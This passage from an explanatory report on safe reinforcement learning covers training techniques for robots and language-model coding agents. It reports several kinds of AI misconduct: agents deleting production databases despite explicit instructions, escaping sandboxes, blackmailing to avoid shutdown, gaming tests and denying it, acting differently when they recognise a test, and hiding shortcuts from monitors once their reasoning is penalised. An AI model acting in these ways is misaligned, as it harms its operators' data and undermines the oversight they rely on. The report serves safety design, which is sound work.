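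The researchers suspected catastrophic forgetting, the problem that intrinsic fear was designed to prevent. Their Pong agent used the A3C algorithm, which trained on the 20 most recent steps and then discarded them. A penalty therefore left the training data much sooner than it would have left a replay buffer.

To test this, they counted how often the agent that had trained under the blocker attempted a violation. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it chose actions at random according to its policy's probabilities or always took the most probable one. The table shows attempted violations per 1,000 episodes.

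| How the agent chose its actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 12 | 3 |
| Always the most probable action | 79 | 0 |

Always taking the most probable action increased the attempts while the agent was still learning, so random choice was not their main cause. They fell sharply only when learning stopped. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a violating action varied between one in a billion and 30%.

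This is strong evidence of forgetting, though it comes from one game and counts attempts by a blocked agent rather than violations by the agent that had only the penalty. Swings this large also make it risky to follow the advice to stop training before release, because the designers might freeze the network just after it has forgotten. They therefore need to test the exact version they intend to release.

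### What the overseer's time costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour with a simple formula:

> time = seconds per observation × observations per attempted violation × attempted violations needed

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a violation once in every 166 observations, and the blocker needed 120 examples of attempted violations. The overseer's total time is therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

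The middle number was low because the agent was untrained and kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had mostly learned not to, and it attempted a violation only once in about 100,000 observations. Teaching a classifier one very simple rule by collecting 120 examples of attempted violations from the trained agent would take 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days of watching around the clock, or 333 eight-hour shifts.

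A better-behaved agent therefore takes longer to supervise in this way. Suppose 120 examples were also enough for the blind corner. An untrained delivery robot that tried to cut the corner on half its passes would supply them in 240 passes, or 12 shifts. A robot that had learned caution in a simulator, and tried it once in 1,000 passes, would need 120,000 passes, or 6,000 shifts. The porter should do the labelling before the robot learns caution, or label a robot that tries to cut corners on purpose while someone is there to stop it.

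Hazards that appear late in a task also take up more human time, because the overseer has to keep watching until the agent reaches them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the character can die by walking off ledges, agents of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing that much play would take at least a year. They suggest calling the overseer only when the agent nears unfamiliar territory, but the system that decides when to call must never miss a new danger. Human oversight also can't work for tasks that are too fast for human reactions and can't be slowed down.

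### Safety critics with a pessimistic bias

A safety critic can learn from outcomes instead of human labels, and block any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold. The critic should lean toward overestimating risk because, as in offline learning, an agent that searches for the best-looking action tends to select actions whose risk the critic has underestimated.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, correct for this by reversing the sign of the pessimism term in conservative Q-learning, so that it raises the estimated risk of unfamiliar actions instead of lowering their estimated value. For a single decision, the estimate settles at

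> *Q*(*a*) = *y*(*a*) + α × (π(*a*)/β(*a*) − 1)

where *y*(*a*) is the risk the data suggest, π(*a*) is how often the current policy takes the action, and β(*a*) is the action's share of the recorded data. If the robot cut the corner on 10% of recorded passes but its latest policy cuts it on 20%, an α of 0.05 raises the estimated risk from 1% to 6%. The critic is thus most pessimistic about actions that the policy has begun to favour faster than the evidence has accumulated.

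At each step the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy until it finds one that passes the check. If none does, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The threshold depends on recent experience:

> threshold = (1 − γ) × (tolerated failure rate − failure rate in the last round of training)

With γ = 0.99, a tolerated rate of 3% and a recent rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate rises above 3%, the threshold becomes negative, and the agent in effect always picks the least risky of its 100 candidates.

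In five simulated tasks, including a car avoiding traps and a four-legged robot learning to walk, the method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or higher rewards. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report the totals only as curves, averaged over four training runs. They state that an agent which learns only from its own failures cannot avoid all of them. Even with the limit on the failure rate set to zero, their agents had quite a few failures early in training, before the critic was accurate. Failure rates typically fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

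They also prove that if designers lower the tolerated rate over time in the right way, total failures grow no faster than the square root of the number of training steps. Training for 100 times as long would raise the limit on failures only tenfold. The proof assumes that all states and actions can be listed, so it gives no usable limit for a robot with a camera.

### Recovery policies

When an action looks too risky, another option is to hand control to a second policy whose only aim is to get out of danger. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a task policy to maximise reward and a recovery policy to minimise the critic's estimate of risk. The critic learns from the rule

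> *Q*_risk(*s*, *a*) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × γ_risk × E[*Q*_risk(*s*′, *a*′)]

where *c* is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise. If the task policy proposes an action whose risk exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

The discount γ_risk and the threshold together determine how early recovery starts. In one navigation task they were 0.8 and 0.3. A violation certain to happen in five steps then has a risk value of 0.8⁵ = 0.33, which triggers recovery. At six steps the value is 0.26, which is too low. If the delivery robot made ten decisions a second, recovery would start half a second before the impact. From 2 metres per second the robot needs 1.2 seconds, or 12 steps, to stop, so the threshold would have to be below 0.8¹², or about 0.07. At a blind corner it would have to be below 0.01, because only 1% of fast passes end in a collision and even a perfectly accurate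 critic would never give the decision to cut the corner a higher risk value than that.

The task policy trains as though its own proposal had produced the recovery policy's result, so it can learn that risky proposals don't advance the task. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task. But the task policy never encounters the harm, so designers should keep the recovery policy available after release, as they would a shield.

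Thananjeyan and colleagues score each method by dividing its total successes by its total violations, after adding 1 to each. On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. It scored three times higher on a real surgical robot that had to steer its tip around obstacles using camera images, with three training runs per method. A higher ratio can come from more successes, fewer violations or both, and the plotted totals suggest that Recovery RL had both on the real robot.

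The scores exclude violations in the data used to pretrain the critic. The researchers collected these violations deliberately, for example by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. The table shows the number of these violations and the share of later ones that happened while the recovery policy was in control. Where it gives a range, the two figures are for recovery policies with and without a learned model.

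| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation | Later violations during recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83–86% |
| Maze, camera images only | 20,000 | 3,466 | 58–72% |
| Lifting a block from among others | 20,000 | 363 | 95–98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 27–55% |
| Real surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

If a violation happens during recovery, the critic detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. Calling a person when the critic detects danger might help if there is still time to act. In every violation on the real robot, the critic had not detected the danger, so this would not have helped.

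Performance dropped sharply without the recorded violations, but the agent may need fewer of them. On the first block-lifting task, 1,000 recorded steps worked well in place of 20,000. If violations made up the same share of the smaller set, it contained only about 18. The hospital could collect that many by driving the robot at foam dummies in an empty corridor, where the violations would harm no one, as in a simulator.

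### Expanding from a safe starting policy

Designers often know one policy that is safe but useless, such as standing still or moving at walking pace. An agent can start with that policy, try slightly different behaviour, and use what it learns to predict what will happen if it departs a little further from the policy.

Small steps matter because predictions are more accurate close to the data. With the braking figures used earlier, the robot stops within 38 cm from 0.9 metres per second and within 45 cm from 1 metre per second. A straight line through those two points predicts the stopping distance from 1.1 metres per second to within 5 mm. From 2 metres per second, the line predicts 1.13 metres but the true distance is 1.4 metres, an error large enough for the robot to hit someone.

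Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, turn this idea into an algorithm called CRABS. The designers supply a safe starting policy and a list of unsafe states, but no model and no recorded violations. The algorithm learns a function *h*, called a barrier certificate, which marks out a region where the agent can stay safe. It must meet three conditions:

- *h* is at least zero in the starting state.
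- *h* is negative in every unsafe state.
- If *h* is at least zero now, it will still be at least zero after the policy's next action, whichever of the predicted next states occurs.

An agent that starts inside the region therefore never leaves it or enters an irrecoverable state, provided the predictions cover what really happens.

CRABS repeats four steps. First, the agent explores inside the region with a slightly randomised version of its policy, falling back on the certified policy when no sampled action is predicted to keep it inside. The algorithm then refits several neural networks that predict the next state, and treats the spread of their predictions as the range of possible outcomes. Next, it retrains *h* by searching for states from which the agent might escape and correcting *h* there. An extra term in this step discourages the region from shrinking. Finally, it improves the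 policy's reward while keeping the policy certified. As the predictions become more accurate, *h* can certify more states.

Luo and Ma tested this on four tasks of balancing or swinging a pole, with two to four numbers describing the state. In three of them, the highest rewards were close to the safety limit. CRABS had no violations in four training runs per task, while earlier methods had hundreds before they earned reasonable rewards. Even on the simplest task, those methods had at least 80 unsafe episodes.

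Recovery RL did not do well in this comparison. It was given 40,000 recorded steps of safe and unsafe behaviour that were not counted against it, but on three tasks it had about as many unsafe episodes as SAC, an ordinary learning algorithm, trained with a penalty of 30 points. On the fourth task it had the most of any method. Recovery RL had good results in its original paper, so the conflict suggests that a critic's usefulness depends heavily on the task.

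CRABS had no violations in its experiments, but it doesn't guarantee this. Luo and Ma point out that nobody can yet prove that the true outcome lies within the spread of several networks' predictions. SAC also ended with higher rewards than CRABS on two of the tasks. In more dimensions, CRABS would need far more data to predict accurately enough, a problem the paper leaves open.

For the delivery robot, the approach is better suited to learning how the robot brakes than to predicting what people will do. The robot can learn how it stops by speeding up a little at a time in an empty corridor. But the theory behind CRABS assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and a nurse who steps out from a corner once in 100 passes breaks that assumption. After 50 uneventful passes, all the networks might predict that the corner is clear.

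### An agent that must try everything

For all these methods, a good enough policy can suffice. A stronger aim is *asymptotic optimality*, which guarantees that in any environment a computer could simulate, the agent's expected reward over time approaches the best it can still achieve from its current position.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or reach a point where it no longer has a real chance of being destroyed. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that has no means of harming itself must have lost most of its abilities.

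Suppose a robot has driven towards a staircase three times, got a poor result each time and decided never to do so again. Some possible environment matches everything the robot has seen but gives it the maximum reward forever after the fourth attempt. If the robot never makes that attempt, it falls short of the best achievable reward in that environment, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The same is true after 300 attempts, and for any other plan the robot keeps having the chance to carry out. To be asymptotically optimal, it must therefore keep trying all such plans forever. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.004%, and that chance falls towards zero as the attempts continue.

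The proof assumes that the real environment does not offer nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent receiving them would have no reason to look for anything better. The paper also proves a similar result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

Designers can avoid this result by giving up the guarantee. An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability may decide that a further test isn't worthwhile. In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% belief that this step will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.59. If the agent instead tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the reward will never come. Another try is then worth at most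 0.46, so it sticks with the first action. It may miss a better action forever, but that seems a reasonable trade for avoiding dangers such as a fall down the stairs.

### Asking a mentor for help

An agent can also learn about a dangerous action without taking it, by asking someone who already knows what it does. The same paper proposes an idealised agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor act in its place when it expects to learn a lot from watching. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs the mentor to step in.

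The paper compares this with having a person block dangerous actions, as in the Atari experiments. Blocking interferes less with the agent, so it is better if the person can recognise every danger. But people avoid many dangerous courses of action because they would never think of them, and they might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed one. A mentor who demonstrates what to do does not need to recognise these dangers.

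Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave an early proof that asking a mentor for help can limit an agent's total losses where some mistakes are permanent. It assumes the true environment is one of a finite number of candidates, each with a finite number of states. The mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. Under those conditions, the agent can outperform its mentor. But the limit on its losses grows in proportion to the number of states, and a robot with a camera may never see exactly the same state twice.

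In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop the assumption of finitely many states. They measure success by the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, which is the product of the probabilities at each step. This is a demanding standard, since an agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. Like Liaw and Plaut, they assume that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

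That assumption isn't enough. Suppose the situations an agent may face fall into 10,000 groups, each with one right answer out of two, and knowing the answer for one group doesn't help with the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns the answers for at most a tenth of the groups and has to guess in the rest. In the paper's construction, each wrong guess adds 0.0025 percentage points of risk on average. After about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent's chance of having avoided catastrophe is around one in 77,000, even though the mentor would have been perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe if the share of steps on which it asks a question shrinks toward zero.

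They get a positive result by also assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm. It asks for help at random now and then, and also whenever the current situation is too far from every one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check keeps each of them cheap. With *n* for the number of dimensions that describe a situation and *T* for the number of steps, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

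> extra risk compared with the mentor: *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 1))
>
> questions asked: *T*^((4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2))

| Dimensions | Questions in a million steps | Extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 464,000 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |

These limits show how quickly the guarantee weakens as situations become more complex. They are worst-case limits with the constants left out, so they are not forecasts.

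The robot has to make deliveries as well as avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must earn reward in an environment with permanent consequences, infinitely many possible states and no resets. They compare the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. By this measure, an agent that wrecks itself early has failed, whereas asymptotic optimality would only require it to do its best in whatever state it was left in. They prove that the average shortfall per step and how often the agent asks for help can both shrink towards zero, under assumptions like those of the earlier paper.

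Both papers also assume that the mentor answers before the agent acts. A robot two steps from a nurse has no time to ask, so it would have to recognise an unfamiliar corner while it could still stop. The guarantees are also relative to the mentor's behaviour, so if the porter who answers the robot's questions habitually cuts blind corners, the robot will learn to cut them too.

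## Training language-model agents against rare harmful actions

A language model learns from people on a far larger scale than a robot with a mentor does. Engineers first train it to predict text that people wrote, which includes many accounts of mistakes and their consequences. A coding agent is a language model that can also run commands, so it can change a program and operate the servers it runs on. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes car rental software. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the same command also deleted the backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

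Suppose a coding agent deletes production data in one of every 10,000 task attempts. By the count used for the delivery robot, the agent must delete data at least four times for a penalty to have an effect of two standard errors, and nine times for three. That means 40,000 to 90,000 attempts. At ten minutes per attempt, 1,000 copies of the agent working in parallel would need 7 to 15 hours. The computing is therefore affordable, but the deletions are acceptable only if they happen somewhere harmless. The count also assumes that the designers can choose the size of the penalty, which the usual way of training these agents largely prevents.

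### How group-based training scores a rare harm

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as the dominant way to fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning without a learned value estimate. It compares several attempts at one task with each other:

1. The current model attempts the same task *G* times.
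2. A program or another model gives each attempt a reward, for instance 1 if the finished code passes its tests.
3. The algorithm converts each reward *r*ᵢ into a score, (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of that group.
4. Training makes the actions in attempts with positive scores more probable and those in attempts with negative scores less probable.

In a group of 64 attempts, the chance of at least one deletion is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁴, or 0.64%, so a deletion turns up in about one group in 157. The other groups provide no evidence about deletions. If training lowers the rate to 1 in 100,000, a deletion turns up in only about one group in 1,560. GRPO normally trains on fresh attempts and then discards them, as the Pong agent's algorithm did, so the model may forget what it learned from one deletion long before the next appears.

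When a deletion does turn up, the size of the penalty may make no difference. Suppose the other 63 attempts all earn the same reward *r*, and the harmful one earns *r* − *C*. Then

> mean = *r* − *C*/64
>
> standard deviation = *C*√63/64
>
> score of the harmful attempt = −(63*C*/64) / (*C*√63/64) = −√63 ≈ −7.9

The penalty *C* cancels, so penalties of 1 and a million produce the same update. (Some versions, such as the one in *MDP-GRPO* (2026), add a small constant to the standard deviation, which matters only for tiny penalties.) Severity cancels too, so an attempt that deletes a database and one that leaves a file badly formatted both score −7.9 if each is the only flawed attempt in its group.

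The penalty has some effect when the other rewards vary. Suppose half the attempts pass their tests and receive a reward of 1, half fail and receive 0, and one of the passing attempts also deletes the database.

| Penalty | Score of the harmful attempt | Gap in score between passing and failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.97 | 2.00 |
| 10 | −7.31 | 0.78 |
| 100 | −7.93 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | −7.94 | 0.008 |

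With a penalty of 1, deleting the database scores about the same as an ordinary failed test. A penalty of 10 brings the deletion's score close to its limit. Larger penalties mostly shrink the gap between the scores for passing and failing, until the model learns almost nothing about the task from that group of attempts.

Girgis and colleagues avoid this by normalising reward and cost separately and combining them afterwards:

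> score = λ_R × (*r* − mean of *r*)/σ_r − λ_C × (*c* − mean of *c*)/σ_c

Here *c* is 1 for an attempt with a violation and 0 otherwise, and each σ is the standard deviation within the group. In the example, the gap between passing and failing stays at 2λ_R whatever happens to the database. The deletion lowers the score of the attempt that made it by 7.9λ_C, so the designers can again choose how heavily to penalize it, and can weight different harms differently.

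Their method adapts its weights like Lagrange multipliers to meet a target rate of violations. They tested it on a grid with lava and a battery that runs down, with a target of 1% for each kind of violation. It learned more stably than a version that mixed reward and cost before normalising. It also kept closer to its targets on a driving benchmark and a mathematics task.

A violation rate of 1 in 100,000 is much harder to measure than a rate of 1%. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 and the agent deletes data in 1 of 10,000 attempts, 90% of batches of 1,024 attempts will contain no deletion. The multiplier would fall after each of those batches, even though the agent was ten times over its limit.

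GRPO also gives every action in an attempt the same score. If the agent ran 200 commands and the last one deleted the database, the 199 harmless commands also score −7.9. The other 63 attempts each score 1/√63, or about 0.13, so if all 64 began with the same 199 commands, the positive scores would exactly cancel the negative one for those commands, and training would discourage only the deletion. Real attempts soon diverge, so the scores cancel only partly and the model may learn to avoid some harmless commands.

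### Sandboxes and provoked failures

Engineers can let the agent practise in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system with working tools and made-up data. If the agent deletes the database there, they can restore it in seconds. Like a simulator, a sandbox makes deletions harmless but no more frequent, so 99.36% of groups still contain none. Engineers therefore have to write tasks that provoke deletions.

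Such tasks can be based on past incidents. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that the PocketOS agent encountered a credential mismatch in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, and then used an access token with very broad permissions. A sandbox could contain the same mismatch and an equally powerful token in a nearby file. If 10% of attempts then ended in a deletion, 99.9% of groups of 64 attempts would contain at least one deletion, and the average would be about six. In a group with six deletions and otherwise equal attempts, each deletion scores −√(58/6), or −3.1.

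Engineers also need a reliable way to detect the failure. A deleted table is easy to detect, but other failures are subtler, such as reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies a task's automatic checks while violating its purpose. For *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) planted ways to cheat in an existing set of coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent has used one. This avoids relying on human inspectors or language-model judges, both of which make mistakes.

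Some models need more provocation than others before they misbehave. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The table shows rates from both sources, along with the share of groups of 64 runs that would contain at least one case of cheating if the rate were the same in every scenario.

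| Model | Runs with cheating | Groups of 64 with at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | over 99.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so designers should measure their own model's rate before planning how many attempts to run. The measurements are rough because Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average also doesn't show which scenarios the cheating happens in. A model that cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%, and it could learn about cheating from only that one scenario.

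When nobody knows what provokes a failure, better sampling can help find examples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a model's internal signals to judge which partly written outputs are heading towards a rare failure, and sample more continuations of those. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), another team alters the internal signals to make a deliberately unsafe version of the model, samples harmful outputs from it, and reweights them to estimate how often the original would produce them. Both methods aim to estimate rates, but designers could also use the resulting failures as training cases.

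*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Engineers should therefore keep working credentials and real customer data out of sandboxes, and monitor the sandboxes' connections for escapes.

### When a model recognises the test

A scenario built to provoke a harmful action can look like a test to the model, which may then act differently than it would in real use. Robots do not have this form of the sim-to-real gap. Anthropic's 2025 case study on agentic misalignment placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. Because the runs were grouped by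 what the model wrote, they may have differed in other ways, but the gap in blackmail rates is large.

Suppose a coding agent would delete data in 1% of real tasks like those in a sandbox, but recognises 80% of the sandbox tasks as tests and never deletes anything in those. The measured deletion rate is then 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate. Training can widen the gap, because a model that holds back from deleting data only when a task looks artificial avoids the penalty as well as one that always holds back. Tasks built from real work sessions, including their irrelevant files, should be harder to recognise as tests.

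Models can also mistake a test for a story. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) worked mainly with two Claude models whose initial training on text predated the publication of the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have read about it. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved significantly more in a related scenario when the AI in it was not named Claude. The researchers suggest that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go.

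### Recorded transcripts and the reasons in them

Designers can also train on transcripts of past sessions, which requires no new failures. In preference training, people or another model compare two transcripts, and a preference model learns to give each one a score *s* such that

> probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B)))

Further training then steers the language model towards high-scoring behaviour. To use the PocketOS incident, designers could cut the transcript just before the deletion and offer two continuations that differ only in the next step, one that deletes the data and one that stops to ask which system the token controls. Changing the names and tools would turn one incident into hundreds of pairs.

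However, the transcripts have to resemble the agent's work. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of the Claude 4 models' misbehaviour to a gap in the safety training data, which was mostly chat-based preference data and included no examples of the model using tools on its own. That kind of data had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for agents.

They first tried to fill the gap with training cases much like the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could reach it unethically, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined to do so. Training directly on these transcripts, without a penalty, reduced misbehaviour less than they expected. Selecting transcripts by a preference model's scores worked even less well, probably because those scores were unreliable in such situations.

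The next version had the same kind of cases, but the researchers instructed the model writing the responses to think about ethics and rules. They removed the instructions before training, leaving only the resulting explanations. They also made a different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each kind of training, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

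| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, AI declines and explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more cases | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data matched the result of training on the largest set of test-like cases, with one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on the advice data also did better on a broader automated assessment, which is stronger evidence that it had learned something general. Training on cases like the test is risky, as in the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. Its blackmail rate was close to zero after such training, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training cases.

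The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to match Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate fell only slightly, to 19%. This fits the view that models generalise better from reasons than from examples alone, although the rewriting probably improved the advice in other ways too.

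For a coding agent, this suggests supplementing sandbox cases with conversations in which an engineer asks whether to run a risky clean-up command and the answer explains what could go wrong and what to check first. The study did not measure accidental deletions, though, and misjudging what a command will do is a different problem from choosing blackmail.

### Penalising what the model writes

Most current agents write out their reasoning before they act, which gives designers a chance to catch a harmful plan early. Google accidentally penalised plans as well as actions, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the result as a reason not to penalise plans.

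*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. They come from a small training run that was not part of any released model. During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that go with taking shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the drop in such talk.

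If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Those the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly fell only from 89 to 80, so the penalty mainly taught the model to leave out the words that triggered it.

A coding agent trained this way might still delete a volume but stop writing beforehand that it is about to do so. The deletion would then be harder to prevent, because developers typically have one model review another's actions and reasoning, as the UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The institute's tests indicate that several properties that make such monitoring possible are already weakening. Designers should therefore penalise the delete command and hide the reasoning from whatever assigns the reward.

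Questioning the agent afterwards is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning. The institute also tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

### Permission checks before consequential actions

A permission check is a simple shield. Before the agent runs a command that it cannot undo, software outside the model holds the command until a person approves it. An instruction in the agent's prompt does not block the command. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the PocketOS agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Fortune (2025) reported in July that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted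 a live database during a declared freeze on changes, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

If a person reviews every deletion and wrongly approves one harmful request in 20, the rate of harm falls from 1 in 10,000 attempts to 1 in 200,000. But if 2% of attempts involve a deletion, only one request in 200 is harmful, and a reviewer who has approved 199 routine requests may not read the next one closely. It is better to require approval only for deletions in production and let the agent delete freely in staging. A token that works only in staging would enforce part of this automatically, and backups that need a separate credential would limit the damage from a wrong approval.

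Refused requests are also useful for training, because they show what the agent would have done, and no one loses data. But they can do harm if other agents see them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could read their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat that had passed, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Designers should therefore keep refused requests out of any record that other agents read.

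Vaid's results also undermine the assumption that attempts are independent. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If deletions spread in the same way, an agent that deletes data in 1 of 10,000 attempts when working alone could do so far more often after a teammate's deletion appears in a shared log.

### Avoiding a harm the model has never caused

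Unlike the delivery robot, which began with no idea that collisions were bad, a language model has read about lost databases before it runs its first command, so it can avoid some harms without ever causing them. The advice data is good evidence for this because the model never faces the dilemma itself in those conversations. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of these texts were specifically about blackmail.

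A model can know a rule and still break it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure, so a list of forbidden methods may redirect an agent to methods that are not on it.

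The text a model is trained on can also lead it to act harmfully. Science fiction contains many AIs that turn on their makers, and Kutasov and colleagues think their models imitated such AIs in situations that safety training had not covered. Later training can reward bad behaviour directly, and the researchers do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

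General knowledge also leaves out local facts. A model may have read many warnings about deleting production data, but the PocketOS agent could not have learned from them what its token allowed it to do, or that the same command would erase the backups. It would have had to check the system or ask someone. Training should therefore reward the agent for finding out what a command will affect before running it, and the sandbox should include cases where the obvious guess is wrong.

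## Choosing a combination and testing it before release

Penalties, simulators, logs and shields fail in different ways, so designers often need two or three of them together. The right combination depends on the hazard as well as the agent. A delivery robot may need one combination to avoid hitting people and another to avoid scraping walls.

### Five questions in order

Designers can work through these questions for each hazard:

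1. How many violations can they tolerate in the real system? A penalty alone takes at least four to nine for each hazard, and usually more. If that is acceptable, as it might be for scraped walls, they can train in the real system with a penalty and stop here.
2. Does a simulator reproduce the harmful event? If it matches recorded near misses, the agent can commit its violations there.
3. Do logs contain the event, or at least the actions and conditions that lead to it? If so, the agent can learn from them before it acts, or the designers can use them to correct the simulator.
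4. Can the designers specify the unsafe states, and can sensors detect them while there is still time to avoid harm? If so, a shield can block the actions that lead there.
5. Can a person intervene in time? If so, the person can approve risky actions, or label them to train an automatic blocker.

Designers who can answer yes to three of the last four questions should normally use all three methods. If all four answers are no, they should not train the agent on that task until they have changed the task, for instance by making the robot slower or keeping a backup that the agent cannot reach.

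| Method | Violations in the real system | Knowledge required | Typical failure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone | At least four to nine per hazard | How to detect a violation, and roughly what the agent gains by risking one | The penalty is too small, or the agent forgets | Violations return after a quiet period |
| Simulation | None in training, some after release | How actions cause harm, and how often the hazard arises | The simulator leaves out a hazard | More near misses in real trials than in simulated ones |
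| Logged data | None in training, some after release | Records of the actions the new policy will take, and of what the earlier decision-makers knew | The policy overrates actions that are rare in the log | The policy often chooses such actions |
| Shield | None if its model is right, a few if it has to learn the model | Which states are unsafe, and how actions lead to them | The model is wrong, or the agent comes to rely on the shield | The shield blocks more actions, or often has no safe action to offer |

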